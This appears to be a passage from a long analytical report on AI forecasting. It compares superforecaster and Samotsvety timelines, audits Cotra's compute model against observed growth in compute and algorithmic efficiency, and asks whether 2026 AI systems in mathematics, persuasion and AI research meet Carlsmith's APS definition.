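OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two sets of numbers, and these releases may well have changed some minds. But the superforecasters had also argued with each other in the meantime, and the group had new members. Without a comparison group or a median for each stage, it is impossible to tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

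The original forecasts were so spread out that the median could have reached 80 percent if just two of the people below it had moved above 80. It could also have reached 80 percent without anyone changing their mind, if four newcomers had joined with forecasts above 80. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how much the new chatbots impressed superforecasters.

### Eighty percent for APS systems, 40 percent for AGI

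In May 2023 the same group gave only a 40 percent chance that AGI, under Good Judgment's $25-an-hour definition, would exist by 2070. The gap between 40 and 80 percent shows how much the forecast depends on which kind of AI is being forecast.

Programs that could do any human job could do the jobs of scientists, generals and chief executives, so almost any AGI of this kind would probably also be an APS system, or close to one. If so, the two medians imply about a 40 percent chance that in 2070 people can build APS systems but don't have AGI. Even if APS systems are feasible by then, the chance of AGI would be only about 50 percent. This arithmetic is rough, since a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities should.

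Part of the gap arises because the AGI has to exist, while the first premise only requires that people could build an APS system. This difference can't explain much, because the group gave a 90 percent chance of strong incentives to build APS systems once they are feasible. Multiplying that by the group's 80 percent for the first premise gives 72 percent, still far above 40 percent.

The group gave AGI only a 60 percent chance by 2100, so it thought AGI by then was less likely than feasible APS systems by 2070. It seems to have expected a long period in which AI outperforms the best humans at some powerful tasks but can't yet do everyone's job cheaply. That would be reasonable for people who think software will excel at hacking or research long before robots can do a plumber's work for $25 an hour.

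The superforecasters apparently thought the definition was fairly easy to meet, much as Carlsmith intended. Aschenbrenner read the same definition and concluded that APS systems would be harder to build than human-level AI in general, so his 25 percent and the group's 80 percent can't be treated as answers to the same question.

The gap also matters to anyone who wants to use the superforecasters' number. Someone who thinks that only cheap, fully general AI could overpower humanity should start from 40 percent, but must also rethink Carlsmith's later premises, because they assume only APS systems.

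### A tournament with several definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute couldn't check forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 in time to award prizes, so for those it rewarded people who accurately predicted what other skilled forecasters would say.

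According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and they were 90 percent confident that it would come between 2035 and 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

Like the first AGI milestone on Metaculus, this one includes a Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its other two tests are answering questions across many fields of expertise and solving programming problems of the kind companies use in job interviews. Passing these tests also has little to do with power. A 50 percent chance by 2060 would probably mean about 60 percent by 2070, which is close to the forecasts for the first premise.

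The tournament's participants also answered a survey in the months after it ended, with no prizes and no discussion. They gave much lower probabilities there, partly because the milestones were stricter. Together with the Good Judgment study, the survey shows how far superforecasters' answers for 2070 depend on the milestone:

| Milestone | Study | Superforecasters' median for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
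| People can build APS systems and afford to | Good Judgment | 80% |
| AI can do any human job for $25 an hour | Good Judgment | 40% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or has an equally profound effect | Tournament survey | 13% |
| World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | Tournament survey | 3.8% |

Strictness can't explain all of this. The two milestones in the middle are similar, yet one median is three times the other. Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI, would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8 percent chance that he would say so by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 42 percent for 2070, which is in line with the Good Judgment group's forecast and far above the survey's 13 percent.

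Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. Superforecasters gave the jump in world output a 3.8 percent chance by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, although a later deadline can't make it less likely. The experts' answers had a larger gap, with 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. People who answer this way probably don't have a settled probability for AI in 2070, and a few words in the question can change their answers a lot.

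The arguments in the tournament were mostly familiar. Those who expected AI early pointed to recent progress and thought that larger models would keep getting better. Those who expected it late thought that new breakthroughs would be necessary, that training data might run out, or that the last part would be the hardest. They also noted that earlier forecasts of AI had often failed. Both sides cited war, which could start an AI arms race or delay research.

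As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI narrowed by about 38 percent, while the spread of AI experts' dates widened by about 35 percent. The superforecasters in the Good Judgment study may also have converged after September 2022, but agreement alone would not make their forecasts more accurate.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions. Its published timelines are for AGI, but they are relevant to the first premise because the group had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings.

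In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of AGI at 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 70 percent for 2070. The eight forecasters' probabilities for 2050 ranged from 44 to 75 percent, and they agreed with each other much more than Good Judgment's 21 forecasters did.

They defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test against a person who answers questions better than 95 percent of people and can consult experts. They were told to follow the spirit of the definition instead of looking for loopholes. Such a system might not beat the best humans at anything, so it might not be an APS system.

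A few months earlier, Samotsvety had published a forecast of a 32 percent chance within 20 years. The new median year was 2041, so the chance over roughly the same period had risen to about 50 percent. The definitions differed somewhat, but the group also gave reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time thinking about AI and using the latest systems, and they now relied more on year-by-year scenarios. Some still gave weight to skeptical starting points such as Laplace's rule.

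The group warned that people who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. Its forecasts are also a weak independent check on Carlsmith's, since most members had read his report first.

### Accuracy on AI

Nobody knows whether superforecasters are good at predicting events decades away. The IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters began in 2011, so their oldest forecasts are only about 15 years old. Their record consists mostly of short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months.

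Carlsmith was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on long-range questions when their written arguments didn't persuade him. He acknowledged that their skill might lie in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into an argument. If so, a superforecaster could be right for reasons missing from the written review.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes, including several on AI benchmarks, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all 38.

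Superforecasters did worse on AI. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. This average can exaggerate the superforecasters' error because it leaves out any advances they correctly thought unlikely. But the experts answered the same questions and gave those advances about two and a half times the probability.

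The superforecasters also misjudged costs. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the price of computation was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range, and developers had spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters had expected by 2024.

The pattern also appeared in other contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked predictions of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress more than any other group. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best.

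Predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead is different from predicting what people will be able to build by 2070. A forecaster could underestimate progress in the 2020s and still be right that AI will later meet an obstacle that takes many decades to overcome. But superforecasters' known errors on AI capabilities mostly come from expecting too little, too late. If they made the same mistake over the longer period, the group's 80 percent was too low, and the five people who gave 20 percent or less were the furthest off.

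## How have the compute model's assumptions held up?

Cotra expected too little progress in her compute model, as the superforecasters did on benchmarks. She was fairly close on chips and spending, but AI training methods improved much faster than she assumed.

Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with the record in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective of February 2026. He took his numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 had graded a newer version of the model against Epoch AI data. Davidson had built that version in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

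| Growth per year | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run, adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it. Over five years, it would grow about 600-fold at the assumed rate and about 140,000-fold at the observed rate.

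### Spending, chips and the size of training runs

The computation in a training run depends on how much a developer spends, how much computation a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Alexander judged Cotra's growth rates for spending and chip prices "pretty close". Cotra left out the length of the run, though developers can train a larger model on the same chips by running them for longer.

Her forecast for the largest training run was also reasonable, though perhaps a little high. Her inputs imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP.

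Cotra's rates for spending and chip prices imply that the largest training run grows only 1.9-fold a year after 2025. This slower period has barely begun, but spending is already growing faster than she assumed. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, estimates that an AI lab's total computation grows about threefold a year. Since the price of computation has recently been rising, a lab's spending on it must be growing at least that fast, compared with Cotra's rate of 1.4-fold.

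Labs use a growing share of that computation to serve customers. By Dwarkesh's account, OpenAI's share was roughly a quarter in 2024 and is now closer to half. If that share rose from a quarter to a half in two years while total computation tripled each year, the computation left for research and training still grew almost 2.5-fold a year. Much of the remaining computation goes to experiments, so the largest single run may be growing more slowly.

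Such growth can't last for decades. If spending on the largest run tripled every year from the level Cotra assumed for 2025, it would reach her ceiling of 1 percent of the largest economy's output in about 2030, more than ten years before she expected. After that, any further progress would have to come mainly from better chips and methods.

The price of computation is the only input that has recently become less favorable to developers. Cotra assumed it would fall steadily, but in 2026 the spot price of renting AI chips rose more than 40 percent from its February low. Dwarkesh adds that Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips. That is about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the spot price.

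Dwarkesh's explanation is that better AI makes each chip more valuable. If an H100 could run an AI system as good as a human software engineer, companies should be willing to pay more than $250,000 a year to rent one, about 15 times the current price. A chip shortage could therefore make training more expensive just as AI becomes very useful, although developers would also have more revenue to pay for it. Cotra's model leaves this out, because its prices fall at the same rate whatever AI can do. Chipmakers have more than 40 years to expand production before Carlsmith's deadline, so a shortage matters much more for a forecast about 2030 than for one about 2070.

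### Faster algorithmic progress

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra warned that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source, the study of image-recognition programs, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. Software for a standard set of optimization problems had improved slightly faster, halving solving times about every 13 months on fixed hardware. A summary of progress in six other fields found halving times between 13 and 36 months. For transformative AI, Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years, which is slower progress than most of this evidence suggests.

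Cotra had two reasons for the adjustment. Researchers could work directly on image recognition because it had a clear test, but they could improve the training of a transformative model only indirectly, because nobody had built one. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said that choosing the rate left enormous room for judgment, and she expected many readers to choose a different one.

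Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for that task but still had many left to find at the frontier of AI.

The adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months means efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year. Even if Cotra had used that rate unchanged, her estimate would have been far below the threefold annual growth in Epoch AI's data.

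Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated an even faster rate, about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

**C = k × log F + b**

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its training methods. The constant k is how much capability rises as compute grows. If b rises by Δb in a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k).

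To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but used the same methods and data. The three families with enough data were all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential of the result gives about six.

The result is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. LLaMA 3.1 has a lower k than the two older families and implies a gain of about 20-fold a year, compared with four- or fivefold for the others. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year, so their study alone can't rule out Cotra's 1.3. But together with Epoch AI's threefold estimate, the study makes her rate look much too low.

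The rate may also have risen since. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and attributed much of the speedup to AI helping with the research. It cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade.

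### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a quarter of what Cotra expected the largest run to use in 2025.

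On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5, might have needed about 3 × 10²⁶.

Kaplan said the figure was low because algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that he also predicted a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Cotra's model covers the cost of a single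 training run, so it leaves out much of this spending.

At first sight, 10²⁶ FLOP makes the anchors look absurdly high. It is a hundred times less than the median for even the lifetime anchor, and 100,000 times less than the median for short horizons. But she stated every requirement in terms of the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to convert the 2026 figure first. The conversion depends on how fast methods have improved over the six years:

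| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | What 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 equals with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 5× | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3× (Epoch AI's data) | 730× | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 47,000× | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 9× (Ho and colleagues, counting only the models with the best methods) | 530,000× | 5 × 10³¹ |

With a threefold gain, a Claude model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but is more than a hundred times short of the short-horizon median of 10³¹. With a sixfold gain it is about halfway to the short-horizon median, and with a ninefold gain it exceeds that median. None of these gains is enough to reach the median for the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight.

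Kaplan's figure doesn't contradict the anchors. It would contradict them only if a model trained with that little computation were already transformative and methods had improved slowly since 2020. If the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are not transformative, transformative AI may still require more.

### One observation, two unknowns

Even a transformative system would not reveal which anchor was right. Cotra's formula divides the compute needed with 2020 methods by the algorithmic progress since then, and a real training run gives only the result. Suppose developers built a transformative system in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who believed that algorithmic progress had been threefold a year would conclude that the system would have needed 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, while someone who believed it had been sixfold would conclude 5 × 10³⁰.

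The direct way to settle this would be to take 2020 methods and add computation until the result was equally capable. That would take between 730 and 47,000 times as much computation as the original run, and it might not work with any amount.

There may be no single conversion rate, because many improvements help more in larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so it would seem trivial to anyone who measured it on small models. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect and assumed the same rate of progress at every scale.

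Pretraining loss doesn't solve the problem of predicting capabilities either. When OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His point applies even more to the anchors, which are supposed to predict capabilities from computation a decade or more ahead.

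Some indirect evidence bears on horizon length, which Cotra had called her biggest source of uncertainty. Alexander argued that horizons of seconds were too short, since AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds but had not become AGI. He thought horizons of years were unnecessary, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. He considered hours to days the most plausible range.

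This argument uses "horizon" to mean the length of a task a finished model can do, but Cotra meant how long a model must act in training before it gets feedback. The two can differ greatly, because a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still complete a task that takes a person hours. Success at such tasks is evidence that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, as Cotra suggested they might, so it slightly favors the anchors that require less computation.

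### The example at the observed pace

The gap in the earlier illustration was 11 orders of magnitude, from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to a requirement of 10³⁴. It closed in about 2051 at the original rate of 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude, the same gap closes in 11 years, in about 2031. Crox got almost the same date from the full model, estimating AGI in 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version.

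Most of the shift comes from algorithmic progress. If spending and chip prices follow the original illustration but algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training becomes affordable in about 2035. If efficiency instead grows at the unadjusted rate from Cotra's main source, the year is about 2044. Her adjustment alone moved the date by about seven years.

The figures for the other anchors also change. The last column below shows them if the fast growth stopped in 2026 and effective compute returned to its original pace.

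| Requirement with 2020 methods | Original pace | One order of magnitude a year | Fast until 2026, then original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 2043 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 10³⁴ (the illustration) | 2051 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2063 | 2035 | 2052 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2071 | 2038 | 2060 |

These dates are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The 2035 and 2038 dates assume growth that would run into Cotra's spending ceiling in the early 2030s. The dates in the last column are more cautious, but her ceilings would delay the later ones too, perhaps by several years.

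By 2022, long before Crox's audit, Cotra had moved her personal median to about 2040, about twelve years earlier than the model's. In the round-number example, the gap would have to close at 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to reach that date, which is faster than she first assumed but only about half the observed pace.

She has since joined METR. In November 2026 she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its safety policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. thezvi quotes the statement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). She did not give a new median date, but her statement is hard to reconcile with the constant rate of algorithmic progress in her 2020 model.

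### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander concluded that Cotra had built a good model but had badly misjudged one number, the rate of algorithmic progress. Developers did use more computation, which she had expected to be the main reason AI improved. Progress in methods has mostly acted like a multiplier on that computation, as she had also expected. If she had known the true rate in 2020, her model would have produced a date near 2030, which few people took seriously at the time.

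Alexander did not claim that the model had been useful as published. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. He cited an explanation from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Hobbhahn had observed that Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the compute requirement but single fixed values for algorithmic progress and chip prices. This made the model overconfident, because it could not represent the chance that methods would improve much faster than expected.

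The blogger nostalgebraist had argued earlier that the model amounted to assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper. After enough decades of falling prices, even a requirement as large as the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now looks likely to arrive before chip progress ends. But he agreed that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

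The LessWrong reply that sided with Yudkowsky on method called this defense too generous. It argued that when someone estimates a quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, as with the number of car dealerships in the United States, the errors partly cancel. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. A guess about something nobody understands can be off by any amount, and so can the product.

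The reply's main example was the evolution anchor. More than 90 percent of its computation comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critic saw no reason why the number of worms should matter to an estimate of how hard it is to build AI. Alexander had answered this sort of complaint by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth, with a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming at one end and a 10 percent chance of helpful aliens at the other. Even if the average looks sensible, the critic argued, nobody should trust the process that produced it.

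Yudkowsky went further and suspected that the conclusion had come before the argument. On this view, an institution can commission a 169-page report, choose someone to write it, and get a sincere answer that does not shock the institution. This can happen without anyone lying if the writer makes many small judgments that all seem reasonable to the people nearby.

The accuracy of the forecast can't prove or disprove that charge, but Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress shows how it could be true. She had evidence for a faster rate but lowered it to be conservative, for plausible reasons, which added years to the result. But she told readers exactly what she had done and invited them to use other numbers. Someone who only wanted to protect a conclusion would have had little reason to point out its weakest part.

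The two sides also disagreed about whether the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had predicted had occurred. In 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Alexander called the change real but too small to explain the compute model's error. The critic thought it was exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky had meant, since GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

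A commenter on the reply partly defended Cotra. The commenter accepted that long reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that using it soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also argued that reinforcement learning was far less efficient than pretraining, so the gain was small compared with the many orders of magnitude that pretraining had provided.

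Kaplan's data suggest that this defense understates the change. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. For those models, improving the second stage of training mattered more than improving the first. But in 2026, pretraining loss began to fall quickly again at both companies. Reasoning models changed how developers turn computation into capability but did not make computation irrelevant, as a complete change of paradigm might have.

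Alexander has good evidence that tracking effective compute was a useful way to think about AI progress in the 2020s. The critics are right that this does little to support the biological anchors, because nobody has yet observed the compute requirement the anchors were meant to estimate. In a later forecast, Kokotajlo reportedly kept the model's framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation AGI would need.

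### Effect on the 2070 figure

Correcting the model's errors mostly raises the probability for Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. Cotra's original model gave only a little more than 65 percent by 2070, largely because the long-horizon and evolution anchors were still partly or wholly unaffordable by then. In the cautious column of the table, the median requirement of every anchor becomes affordable by about 2060. With her original weights, the model's probability for 2070 would then be between 80 and 90 percent.

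The model caps the probability of transformative AI at 90 percent, regardless of data on chips, spending or efficiency. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about whether enough computation and better methods would produce transformative AI at all, and much less is about whether anyone could pay for the training run.

How much this should change the 65 percent forecast depends on how someone arrived at it. A reader who took the figure mainly from Cotra's model should now be above 80 percent. Carlsmith also considered Davidson's study and the survey of researchers, which the audit doesn't affect, so the same correction would raise his figure by less. For a reader who agrees with Yudkowsky that the anchors carry no information, the audit shows only that developers are gaining effective compute about three times as fast each year as Cotra expected. That is a reason to expect capable AI sooner,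 but this reader would have to judge how much compute is enough from what the systems built with it can do.

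## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition?

In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By December 2026 the leading models plausibly have both, and they have outperformed experts at several tasks on his list. Whether that makes them APS systems depends mostly on how much of a task a machine has to do without human help.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

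Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list, and AI's most famous scientific results of 2026 are in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

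Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each, and superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year.

Claude did not work alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered. The collaboration took months of repeated, expert-guided work, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding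 a really fast horse" in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

AI needed less help to refute the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of up to three variables to have a specified value. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above zero. Hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis.

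OpenAI and Anthropic published separate refutations on 26 October. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm does more than a refutation requires, because it counts all the solutions rather than only checking whether one exists.

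In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, discussed what work this leaves for people. Researchers used to solve problems and also check and explain the solutions themselves. He now expected AI to do much or most of the solving and people to do the rest, at least until the following year.

These systems have clearly done mathematics that the best humans had failed to do, but it is less clear that this brings power. The new 3-SAT algorithms are theoretical and don't make any practical software faster. One of the first things the computer scientist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI was whether the result endangered encryption, and the company was reasonably sure that it did not. A proof that broke encryption would more clearly bring power.

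Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a model can try thousands of flawed arguments and Lean will reject them all, whereas no comparable tool exists for checking a military plan. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky took the opposite view, noting that people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI.

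### Persuasion

The best direct comparison with top humans is in persuasion, which Carlsmith also listed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the scale.

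| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row adds up to a slightly different total from the others because it compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment.

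The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

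In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The advantage still counts, because nobody who uses AI for persuasion has to slow it down, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't restrict how a system outperforms people.

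The larger doubt is how much power such conversations bring. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers paid to have a conversation, whereas a political campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Experienced politicians or negotiators might have done better than the debaters, especially in person.

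Still, persuasion comes closest to what Carlsmith described. Once the researchers wrote the instructions, the AI handled the whole conversation and was more persuasive than some of the most skilled people they could recruit.

### AI research

A system that excels at AI research could help build more powerful successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this work, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight open-ended tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model or human expert only described experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

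Their main measure is how efficiently a model uses that time:

**compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed, for the same score**

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

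Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. The experts had worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, but they were probably not the best researchers in the world, so a model that beats the best of two or three of them may still do worse than the world's best researcher.

None of 540 submissions by AI models, and none by the human experts, contained a structural component that was new to the literature. Most of the experts' work combined known methods, and 8 percent changed at least one of them. Forty chip hours may be too little time for anyone to invent a new component.

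The models relied heavily on having a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. *TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

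Models do worse on tests that depend more on that kind of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

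How AI companies work is also evidence about automation. After its investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the recent speedup in the company's progress, though it considered the figure very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, but they saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic has a strong reason to automate its research, so its continued reliance on people suggests that it can't yet do without them.

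### Hacking

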